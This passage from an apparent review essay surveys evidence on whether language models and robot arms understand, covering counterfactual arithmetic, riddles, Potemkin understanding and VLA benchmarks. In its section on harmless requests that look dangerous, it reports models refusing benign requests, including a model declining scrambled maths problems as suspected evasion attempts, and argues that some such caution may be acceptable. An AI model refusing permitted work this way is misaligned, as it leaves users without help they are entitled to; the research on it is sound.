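Being precise about T also helps to interpret failures. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a language model must predict what someone believes about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could pass the original test but failed a version in which the bag was transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. Later researchers traced many such errors, which look like failures to understand beliefs, to gaps in what models know about the physical world. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. Likewise, a robot that ignores a rolling ball could be failing because it understands very little about balls, even if it understands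 a good deal about children.

### Different ways of understanding

A pluralist can also hold that two systems understand the same thing in different ways. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) contrast human understanding, which relies on compact causal models and needs few examples, with the enormous number of correlations that large networks learn. They use Newton's account of planetary motion as an example of human understanding and cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a possible example of a new kind. They suggest that AI has probably produced "new species in a larger zoo" of related concepts, each better suited to some problems than others.

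They expect statistical models to do best where there is a huge record of past cases and performance matters most, and human intelligence to do best where knowledge is limited and causes are clear. On the shopping street, correlations might be enough for the Saturday crowds, but causal understanding would be more useful on the day a film crew covered the pavement in artificial snow.

But this contrast doesn't neatly separate machines from people, since people often drive by habit. Mitchell and Krakauer were also writing about the language models of 2022, and researchers have since found a network that learned a compact rule for addition.

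Mitchell and Krakauer also report a survey in which 480 natural-language processing researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Respondents had to decide for themselves which sense to use, so some who gave opposite answers may have agreed about what such models could do.

Even a single definition of understanding can give a mixed answer. Freeborn (2026) proposes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably linked to the thing itself and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. Their internal symbols don't correspond to the parts of the thing being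 modelled, and the systems don't explicitly reduce it to something more basic and unify different cases only weakly. A robot that uses deep learning might predict safe speeds well without separate internal states for reaction time and braking, or any connection between its rule for vans and its rule for hedges.

Lin draws a simpler distinction between functional understanding, which is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and human-like understanding, which depends on having a body and experiences. Lin thinks that current language models have a lot of functional understanding in limited areas, but no human-like understanding. On this view, we don't have to say either that a model thinks like a person or that it understands nothing. But the distinction is too coarse to classify the robot. Lin lists a body, continued learning and a stable internal state among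 the things language models lack, and a robot could have all three without having any experiences.

### A concept that travels

Chen and colleagues want people to choose a sense of "understanding" and state it. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, focuses more on how the sense changes with what people are doing. "Explanation" means slightly different things when friends discuss a quarrel, when scientists discuss an experiment and when a teacher introduces calculus, and none of these is its one real meaning. Stokhof calls such concepts "travelling concepts" and argues that understanding is one of them.

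The way people use the word "understand" supports this. Judgements about understanding often involve a comparison, as with "tall". A girl can be tall for a twelve-year-old and short for a basketball player. A pupil can understand calculus well for a school student but badly for a mathematician, and a civil engineer needs to understand it in a different way. The robot might understand pavements well for a delivery robot but badly for a postman.

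Stokhof's example of a skill without its context is a watch that reminds him to stand up every hour. It keeps reminding him when he is ill, because it has no information about his illness and no way to work out that the reminder is now inappropriate. He concludes that the watch doesn't understand. So a pluralist can still say plainly that something doesn't understand, and might say this of a robot that drives slowly past a falling toddler, at least about the reason for slowing.

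He calls his position pluralism without relativism. Nature, including human bodies and needs, limits how people can use a concept, and each use must have a point. But his pluralism is narrower than that of Chen and colleagues. He starts from Wittgenstein's idea that understanding is an ability, and he denies that it could simply be a particular inner structure. Defenders of the internal-model account would therefore say he has already taken a side.

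Stokhof also thinks that calling a chatbot's ability "understanding language" splits that concept in two, because people's use of language is always part of a life that includes physical action. He leaves open whether the two concepts would become one again if a machine could both talk and act. Much would depend on whether people accepted such machines as participants in their activities.

### Whether pluralism avoids the question

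A mother who asks whether the robot understands that her son might run out will not be satisfied with the answer "it depends on what you mean." Critics can add that some uses of a word are better than others. Biologists, for example, had good reasons to stop calling whales fish. One sense of "understanding" may also explain more than the rest, and listing the alternatives may only delay finding it.

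Pluralists can reply that the purpose of a question usually determines which sense of understanding matters. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most for a machine used as a tool, which favours the ability account. Someone who studies a machine to learn about minds might prefer the internal-model account. For a therapist or a companion, history and experience plausibly matter more. The mother wants to know whether a tool will slow down for her son, and engineers can investigate that without deciding what understanding is.

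Debating whether an AI system understands something without defining "understand" can have serious consequences. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists debating whether a system understands anxiety. One cites its internal representations, another its test results, and a third its training and interactions, while the fourth asks whether it experiences anxiety. They will talk past one another until they say what they mean by understanding, and a decision about whether the system may prescribe medication could depend on which evidence is accepted. Chen and colleagues point out that conflicting definitions of fairness have already caused public disputes about AI.

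However, more than one kind of evidence can be relevant to the same purpose. A company that wants to release the robot cares about how it will drive, including on streets where nobody has tested it, so the company has a reason to look inside the network too. It can do this without adopting the internal-model account if it takes understanding to be the ability itself and treats the internal states as evidence of how far that ability extends.

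The company also wants to sell robots, so it might choose whichever sense of "understand" is easiest to satisfy. It could say that its robot "understands children" because it passed a driving test, and let customers imagine that the robot cares about children. Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing S and T until the claim matches the evidence. Customers would know what they were buying if the company used a less catchy slogan, such as "Without an operator, this robot slows for children and parked vans on the streets where we tested it."

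Searle would not accept any of this as an answer, because he thinks that running a program never gives a machine literal understanding. Pluralists can't refute him by listing other ways people use the word "understanding". Someone looking for a companion may have good reason to care whether a machine knows what it is like to be afraid for a child, but their reason for caring doesn't determine whether the machine has ever felt fear.

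## Evidence from language models: stored answers or working out

Most of the evidence about retrieval comes from text, because language models are much easier to test than physical robots. Researchers can change one word of a question and ask it again. This evidence bears on whether a model works out its answers or reproduces stored ones, and on whether it can tell which of its methods a question calls for. These are separate questions, though people often confuse them. For example, a delivery robot that slows for every small upright shape works out its responses but misjudges when to slow down.

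Lin considers it a common misconception that language models only repeat their training data, but grants that they sometimes recite passages word for word. Lin recommends checking whether a particular answer is a near copy. Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they usually alter a familiar task and see whether the answer changes as it should.

### Sums with something changed

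In 2024, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues published tests of GPT-4 on altered versions of familiar tasks, including addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The right-hand column adds up to nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1, and the next column then also adds up to nine. A model that had only stored base-10 sums would answer 89. GPT-4 got a fair number of answers right in unusual bases, so it was not just reciting sums. It did much worse than in base 10, though, which means it did not apply a general method reliably.

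Small models still fall back on what they have memorised. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two models, with 7 billion and 3 billion weights, problems whose rules contradicted familiar facts. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their written reasoning, the models often used the familiar fact instead of the new rule.

*Executable Counterfactuals* tests a harder kind of change, in which the model must first infer a hidden value. A base-9 question states everything the model needs, but people often ask what would have happened in a case where they know the outcome and only some of its causes. For example, suppose a robot with a reaction time of 0.3 s took 1.95 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, and we want to know how far it would have travelled from 0.5 m/s. We first have to infer that it braked at only 0.75 m/s², perhaps because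 the paving was wet, and then use that value to get about 0.32 m. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o got 93.1% right when it only had to change a stated value, and 68.6% when it first had to infer a hidden one. The second kind of problem is closer to the "what if things had been different?" questions that Woodward associates with explanation.

The best-known test of this type uses GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Models that had memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions, and all 25 models tested did at least slightly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

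That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one question aren't 50 independent questions, since a hard question tends to be hard in every version. Once they accounted for this, the change in accuracy was statistically significant for only 8 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for that removed the effect in 4 of the 8.

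The remaining failures had different causes. One model, Phi-2, did as well on the new versions as on the originals when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it set up the calculations correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. All 20 models had under 30 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

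### A clause about small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on knowing when a skill applies. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Across the models, clauses like this reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the clause didn't help much.

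These models had no stored answer of 185 to this question. They reached it by subtracting, which they knew how to do, but the question didn't call for subtraction. The pavement robot makes a similar mistake when it slows for a kneeling adult.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested whether extra text alone makes a problem harder by replacing the misleading clauses with neutral filler. Filler without digits had no detectable effect, so length did not explain the drop in accuracy. Filler that contained a number lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and a clause that seemed relevant lowered it by about 10. So the models reacted partly to the presence of a number and partly to what the clause seemed to be about.

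Distractions affect some models much more than others. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems as Mirzadeh and colleagues but increased the amount of distracting material in steps. Performance collapsed for GPT-4o mini, from 2024, but not for two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Stronger models can also solve most of the problems they otherwise would when the text is scrambled. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from an American mathematics competition in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the words, wrote the text in a zigzag or mixed two problems together letter by letter. In nearly every case, they explained how to undo the change. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while two open models lost about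 half. This counts against the idea that the best models depend on a problem's exact wording. It is weaker evidence against stored answers, because a model that unscrambles the text recovers the original problem, which dates from 2024 or 2025 and may have been in its training data.

The same researchers gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last one. Open models did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. In the open models whose attention the researchers examined, the middle and later layers still directed 10% to 16.5% of it to the earlier problems. So self-attention, which Dreyfus's critics can point to, doesn't filter out everything irrelevant.

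### Riddles without the trick

A sum with new numbers still needs the same method. Researchers can make a more demanding test by changing the method a problem needs while keeping its appearance.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions with new details and new solutions. The models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered puzzles, often giving the original solution even though it was no longer correct.

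*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on famous puzzles that had been changed so that the answers were trivial, and the models often failed. Every model did better when the same trivial questions were put into new stories that no longer resembled the originals. Since the logic was the same in both versions, the extra failures on the first came from its resemblance to the famous puzzles, not from the difficulty of the questions.

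In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested models and people on riddles and on altered versions that remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, three days later, so there is nothing to solve. They wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred adults, who each answered six questions, got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

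The models made 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles by looking for a trick where there was none. To check whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Some could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to answer the altered version correctly. This is hard to explain if the model works out each answer from the question.

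But the models often did switch methods when a riddle was altered. They looked for a trick in 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched on the large majority, and its overall accuracy was 91%. The comparison with people is also less fair than it looks, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, while most of the riddles were probably in the models' training data. Someone who has heard the riddle about the cowboy's horse many times might also blurt out "Friday" before noticing the Monday. None of the models used the mode in which they write out their reasoning before answering, which might have helped them detect the change.

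The experiment shows that familiarity can lead strong models to use the wrong method when they answer immediately, but it doesn't establish that they can't tell the two cases apart.

### Potemkin understanding

People who can define something can usually also recognise it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models can define something and still fail to recognise it, and that this undermines the common practice of giving them exams designed for people. The title refers to Potemkin villages, supposedly façades with nothing behind them.

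The argument starts from how exams work. An exam asks only a few of the questions one could ask about a subject, and it is a fair test of people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Imagine that everyone has one of three ideas of a haiku:

- a poem of three lines with 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which is the correct idea here;
- a poem of three lines with 5, 8 and 5 syllables;
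- any poem of three short lines.

An examiner can find out who has the correct idea with one question, by asking whether a poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku. Only someone with the correct idea will say no. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that does this a keystone set. In their notation, an interpretation f assigns 1 to every valid example or definition of a concept and 0 to every invalid one, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set S is a keystone set if, for every interpretation f that people actually have,

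f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

A machine may interpret a rule in a way that no person does. Suppose it accepts haiku with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, unless they are about frogs. It answers the examiner's question correctly and then rejects a valid haiku about a frog. The exam therefore works for machines only if they misunderstand things in the ways people do. Wittgenstein described the same problem with a pupil who added 2 correctly only up to 1000.

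Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether language models can use concepts they define correctly. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to judge whether something was an example of a concept, to produce an example, and to edit one. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% at editing them. The models got about 27.5% of the judging questions wrong, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

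The researchers also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. With the same scaling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so between 1% and 2% of the time. A system with a strange but consistent idea of a haiku would judge its own examples consistently, so GPT-4o's failures look more like inconsistency than a strange understanding of the concept.

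A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, disputes the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Students often memorise definitions for exams without being able to use them, so a definition isn't a keystone for people either. The study also had no human participants to compare with the models. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, because its author doubts that people would fail as often.

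Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They simulated stricter exams, which required a correct definition and several correct judgements, and found that passing them was only slightly better evidence of understanding. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that had an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Many people with a decent grasp of Pareto optimality would fail this test too.

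These criticisms weaken the measurements more than the argument about exams. The argument requires only that machines can misunderstand in ways people don't, and the car that braked when its dashboard light was on is already an example of that. It is less certain how often language models misunderstand in this way, and the models in the study are now old.

More recent work finds similar gaps, but not everywhere. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ability to say what a character in a story knows with their ability to use this, for example to predict what the character will do. A model might be asked whether a shopper knows the milk is sour, or whether she will buy it. On one set of stories, a Llama model got 99.4% of the first kind of question right and 27.5% of the second. On another set, the gap never exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and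 on a third, a Qwen model did better at the second kind. Changing how the questions were asked also closed part of the gap. This suggests that, at least some of the time, a model has the relevant information but doesn't use it unless something in the prompt leads it to.

If the pavement robot had a similar gap between what it could state and how it drove, a different instruction might narrow the gap.

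### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about how to kill someone without being caught. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process only wants to stop a program. A model that refuses to answer has responded to the word "kill" and missed what the question is about, just as a robot that slows for a poster of a child has responded to the child's shape.

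XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures this with 250 harmless requests of that sort and 200 similar ones that a model should refuse. It needs both sets for the same reason the robot's tests need both the poster and the ball.

Mistaken refusals still occur in strong models. In the experiment with scrambled mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, far more than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Golikov and colleagues found from the responses that the model had mostly refused to answer, rather than reasoned badly. It declined the vast majority of problems that involved rearranging symbols, although the problems were harmless. They suspect that its safety training or filters treat such text as an attempt to get round its restrictions, because people do disguise harmful requests in this way. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.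 The 52% figure also doesn't measure how often the model refuses ordinary, unscrambled questions.

If they are right, the model has learned a sign that often accompanies danger and responds to it even when there is no danger. But a separate filter may have made the mistake. Lin describes how companies can filter a model's inputs and outputs, whereas safety training changes the model's own weights. If a filter blocked the scrambled problem, the model may never have processed it. Similarly, a delivery robot could have a simple sensor, separate from its neural network, that stops the wheels whenever anything comes within half a metre. If the robot stopped for a mannequin, that wouldn't show that the network had mistaken the mannequin for a child.

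It may also be reasonable to accept some mistakes of this kind. Refusing to explain how to stop a program wastes a minute, while answering the wrong person could lead to a death. Slowing for posters involves the same trade-off. But a system that understands the context should need less of this caution, because it can more often tell which case it is in.

### Where the answers come from

Altered tasks give only indirect evidence of whether a model is recalling stored answers. Laura Ruis and colleagues tried a more direct method in a 2024 study, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents contributed to the answers of two models, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 35 billion. For each document and answer, they calculated how the answer's probability would change if the document had counted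 for slightly more in training.

Some questions were factual, and others were simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For the mathematics questions, the influential documents seldom contained the answer. Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, and they often showed how to do the calculation, as a formula or computer code.

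This counts against the view that models answer such questions by finding a stored solution. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers' method gives estimates and they examined only a small part of the training data. The missing answers could be in the rest, but that wouldn't easily explain why the same documents helped with many different slopes.

The finding also helps explain the failures on the kiwi problem. A model that stored only answers would have none for a new question about Oliver. If a model has instead learned a general procedure for word problems, such as subtracting when the text says "but five of them", it can handle new numbers but will still go wrong when the five don't need subtracting. Models of this kind can work out an answer and still misjudge whether the procedure applies.

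### Problems nobody had solved

Retrieval is a less plausible explanation when a problem is new. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collects 23,777 puzzles that people posted on a website between 2014 and 2026, including riddles, ciphers and logic problems. For six of the nine models tested, 254 of the puzzles appeared only after training had ended, so those models can't have learned the published answers. The benchmark uses these puzzles to check whether a high score depends on old ones. The best model, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8% of a shared set of 255 puzzles, and 17 of those puzzles were not solved by any of the nine models. A new puzzle may still closely resemble an old one, since setters reuse each other's ideas.

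ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, makes this kind of borrowing harder. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the same standard conditions.

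That is a very large gain in six months, and stored answers can't account for much of it, because a player who doesn't yet know the rules has nothing to look up. It also weakens the claim that such systems have only what Beckmann and Queloz call crystallised understanding, since finding the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it is close to what they mean by fluid understanding. But on the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when it ran with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the record of play. Part of the difference between failing and succeeding therefore came from outside the model's weights, from how the system kept track of what it had already seen.

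Open problems in mathematics are an even stricter test, because nobody has published an answer that a model could have memorised, unless specialists have overlooked one. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of the 68 problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set, in a run with a fixed budget. Two real solutions are enough to refute the claim that such models can only repeat what people have already written. The other 66 problems don't show that the model was merely retrieving answers, since experts have failed to solve them too.

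### New games and familiar streets

Success at new problems is weaker evidence that a model can tell when a learned rule applies. An unfamiliar game looks little like earlier ones, so the player is less likely to use the wrong method. The player can also try a harmless move and see what happens. Riddles without a trick are difficult because they closely resemble material the model has learned well. A shopping street is more like the riddles, since nearly everything on it resembles something in the recordings. The robot also can't safely test whether a child is behind the van by driving past at full speed.

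A model may also follow a rule correctly without being able to identify what made the rule apply. *TempoBench* (2025) tested this with formal systems that change step by step according to fixed rules. Leading models predicted between 75.3% and 96.0% of the steps correctly, but they did much worse at identifying which inputs a particular result had depended on. No model, however long it reasoned, exceeded 66.1% precision, so at least a third of the inputs it named had made no difference.

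The errors also varied with the kind of model. Models that answered without extended reasoning named about 94% of the inputs that mattered, but more than half of the inputs they named were irrelevant. Models that reasoned at length named fewer irrelevant inputs but missed nearly half of the ones that mattered. A robot that made the first kind of error could slow at the right moment for a ball behind a van, but give the lamp post and the colour of the shop door as reasons along with the ball and the van.

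## Evidence from robot arms: replaying a movement or adapting it

Researchers also give altered versions of familiar tasks to robots, mostly simulated arms that pick things up from a table and put them somewhere else. An arm that puts a bottle in a basket may be locating the bottle and working out how to reach it, or it may be repeating a movement that succeeded in training. Repeating the movement, which Ryle would have called a habit, works only while the bottle stays where it was in training.

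### High scores on familiar tasks

The usual test is LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tasks such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", each with 50 human demonstrations. Researchers mostly report results on four groups of ten tasks, and by 2025 the leading VLAs succeeded in over 90% of attempts. Zhou and colleagues think these scores are inflated. The test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and the differences are too small for a viewer to notice.

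Their own test, LIBERO-PRO, changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5). When objects swapped places, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reprints the full scores, in which π0.5 succeeded between 8% and 20% of the time in the other three groups. When the task changed, none of the three models succeeded more than 1% of the time.

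The same models usually stayed above 90% when the objects had new colours or the instruction had new wording. Zhou and colleagues give little weight to these results because an arm that repeats its old movement will pass both tests. OpenVLA averaged 52% across all the changes, but it never succeeded when it needed a different movement.

Besides removing the bottle of salad dressing, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with alphabet soup in one demonstration, and the arm picked up the soup when the instruction asked for salad dressing. When the instruction was "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before. In another demonstration, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction asked for both.

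Picking up soup after a clear request for salad dressing is a plainer mistake than acting on the instruction "xxx", so it is more informative. It isn't obvious what a robot should do when told "xxx". Its training contained no recording in which the right response was to stay still, and a new kitchen assistant given a garbled order might also guess from what was on the table.

### A fault in the test

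Users of LIBERO-PRO have reported a fault that affects two of its five changes. As Singh and Kanjilal explain, the software stores each task in a file and takes the instruction from the file's name. When LIBERO-PRO changes the wording or the task, it edits the file's contents but not its name. The programs that researchers commonly use to run the test therefore give the robot the old instruction.

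This makes the rewording test the same as the standard test, since the robot never receives the new words. The problem is worse in the changed-task test, where the software gives the robot the old instruction and then checks whether it has done the new task. A robot that followed its instructions perfectly would score close to zero.

Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instructions were used for each published score, but they report a re-run of π0.5 by another user, who made sure that the model received the new instructions. Its success rate on changed tasks was 26%, compared with 1% in the published results, and it still scored 96% on reworded instructions. These figures are provisional because they come from a discussion thread on the project's website and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat the re-run. But the explanation of the fault is specific enough that the 1% is no longer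 good evidence that π0.5 ignores instructions.

The result for moved objects still holds because that test leaves the instruction unchanged. π0.5 scored 27% on it in the re-run, close to the published average of 21%. Singh and Kanjilal also ran π0.5 themselves on one group of tasks, LIBERO-Object, in which the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. The model succeeded in all 200 ordinary attempts, but in only 19.5% of attempts where objects had swapped places.

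The demonstration with "xxx" is harder to assess. If the nonsense was entered through the edited file, the robot never received it, so the demonstration isn't evidence that the robot ignores instructions. But there is other evidence that VLAs do. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, the robot followed the camera's position and ignored the instruction. Hou and Zhao (2026) changed the instruction while keeping the objects on the table in place, and found that leading VLAs largely ignored what it asked for.

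Singh and Kanjilal's own tests also count against the strongest version of the criticism, that these models only replay what they have memorised. They moved the object the arm had to pick up further and further along one edge of the table. π0.5 succeeded in 91% of attempts when the object was 7 cm from its usual place, about 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm and 11% at 28 cm. At 35 cm it always failed, even in the tasks where the object was still within reach. An arm that repeated its old path exactly would miss an object that had been moved 14 cm. So π0.5 adapts its movement to the object's position, but less reliably the further the object is from where it was in the demonstrations.

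LIBERO-Plus, another test built on the same tasks, has 10,030 variants that alter things such as the camera angle, the lighting, the layout and the arm's starting position. Its main finding, according to SourcePulse's *LIBERO-plus*, a listing of the project's software, is that success fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera angle or starting position. Newer models do much better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across all the variants, without extra training on them. The model attempted each variant only once, and many of the variants change what the camera shows more than what the arm should do. A high score is therefore better evidence that a robot copes with distractions than that it can choose a different movement when the task requires one.

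### Why a network might ignore its instructions

LIBERO's recordings do little to train a network to use the instructions. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the ten tasks in LIBERO-Object to predict the instruction from a single camera image, and it almost always did so with high confidence. If one arrangement of groceries always appears with "pick up the salad dressing", the instruction adds no information to the image.

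They express this in terms of entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain something is. Let a be the arm's movement, v the camera image and ℓ the instruction. Then

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left-hand side is how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the movement for someone who already has the image. It can't exceed the right-hand side, which is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. For LIBERO-Object, the estimate of the right-hand side is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, or practically zero. A network that ignored every instruction could therefore match the recordings almost as well as one that followed every instruction. The pavement robot's recordings have the same weakness, since the robot's location predicts its speed nearly as well as the presence of children does.

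Their remedy, a system called BayesVLA, first learns from images alone which movements are possible in a scene. It then learns to choose among those movements according to the instruction, so that the instruction provides information the image can't. The improvement on LIBERO-Object was small. With swapped positions, BayesVLA scored 21%, against 17% for π0.5, and on changed tasks it scored 10% against 1%. The gain on changed tasks is doubtful, because π0.5 also scored 10% on them in the re-run with the new instructions.

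BayesVLA did better on a test its makers designed, with varied layouts and training recordings that included 75 different instructions. It placed familiar objects correctly in 84% of attempts, compared with 48% for π0.5, and unfamiliar ones in 56%, compared with 38%. The makers attribute its low scores on LIBERO to the small variety of instructions in the training data. If so, a better design can't make up for recordings in which the instructions hardly matter.

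### A heavier carton

A robot can see that an object has moved, but a full carton of milk may look just like an empty one. To lift it suitably, the robot has to connect the word "full" with weight, and weight with how to lift. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, examined both whether VLAs carry information about weight and whether they use it. (This is Xinnuo Xu, who was not involved in BayesVLA.)

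Xu trained probes on the internal activity of seven VLAs to predict twelve properties of everyday objects. Five were physical: mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size. The others included category, material, price and whether the object is known for making a sound. For mass, the probe predicted which of two objects was heavier, so guessing would be right half the time. For category, it chose one label from a list. Xu tested each probe on objects that were not in its training data.

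On average, the probes predicted every property better than chance, but they did poorly on the physical ones. Using the activity at the object's name in the instruction, they predicted mass with about 69% accuracy, which is 19 percentage points above chance, compared with 41 points above chance for category. Fragility and mass ranked tenth and eleventh of the twelve properties.

The gap between mass and category looks larger than it is because a probe with two options can beat chance by at most 0.5, while one with ten can beat it by up to 0.9. Sound and price are fairer comparisons for mass, since they were also predicted from pairs of objects. They were 0.31 and 0.30 above chance, so the information about mass does seem to be weak.

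Training on robot data weakened some of this information further. Xu compared each VLA with the model it started from, which was trained on images and text. In the activity at the object's name, 11 of the 12 properties became harder to read after robot training. The scores for fragility, mass and deformability fell by 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07, three of the four largest drops. But in the activity produced by the camera image, mass became easier to read, by 0.08. Robot training seems to have weakened the link between an object's name and its weight while slightly strengthening the link between its appearance and its weight.

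To test whether the models used this information, Xu then gave six of them 23 LIBERO tasks with heavier objects. In 13 tasks, the container was sealed, and only the instruction indicated the change. For example, a carton of milk weighed 308.9 g instead of 31.7 g, and the instruction called it a "full carton of milk". In the other ten tasks, the instruction stayed the same, but the camera showed coffee or soup in an open mug or bowl.

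Xu also changed the wording but not the weight, calling the object a "carton of milk" or an "empty carton of milk". Without these controls, one couldn't tell whether a robot had responded to the weight or just to an unfamiliar phrase.

People lift heavy things later and more slowly than light ones. To find out whether the robots changed their lift at all, Xu compared the ten commands that each model issued from the moment the gripper closed. The comparison used the ratio

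R = (average difference between the two conditions) / (average difference between repeated runs of the same condition).

If R is about 1, the heavier object changed the commands no more than repeating the same task would. Most results were close to 1. For example, when the instruction mentioned a full container, R was 0.99 for π0.5's upward movement.

Three models did change their lift, but none of them adjusted it to the object's weight. SmolVLA lifted more slowly for "full carton of milk", "carton of milk" and "empty carton of milk", so it was responding to the new wording. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when coffee or soup was visible, whereas people lift more slowly.

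SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% when the instruction named a full container, but it fell nearly as much when the instruction named an empty one. For every model, going from "empty" to "full" reduced success by at most 8 percentage points. The drop to 12% would therefore have been misleading on its own, because it looks like a failure to handle the weight.

There are several reasons for caution. Xu worked alone and simulated all the lifting. The language model GPT-4.1 supplied the property labels that the probes learned to predict, and Xu checked only some of them against measurements or human judgements. In these checks, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the heavier of two objects about 84% of the time. Xu did not check the labels for friction, price and three other properties. The lifting test doesn't rely on GPT-4.1's labels, because Xu calculated the weights from the volume and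 density of the contents.

The robots also may not have needed to change their lift. A strong arm may be able to raise 300 g in the same way as 30 g, and a person who knew this wouldn't necessarily slow down. This argument is strongest for π0.5 and VLA-JEPA in the tests with sealed containers, where their success hardly changed. It is weaker for the tests with visible contents, where π0.5's success fell from 90% to 77% and a mug of coffee dropped out of its gripper in one attempt.

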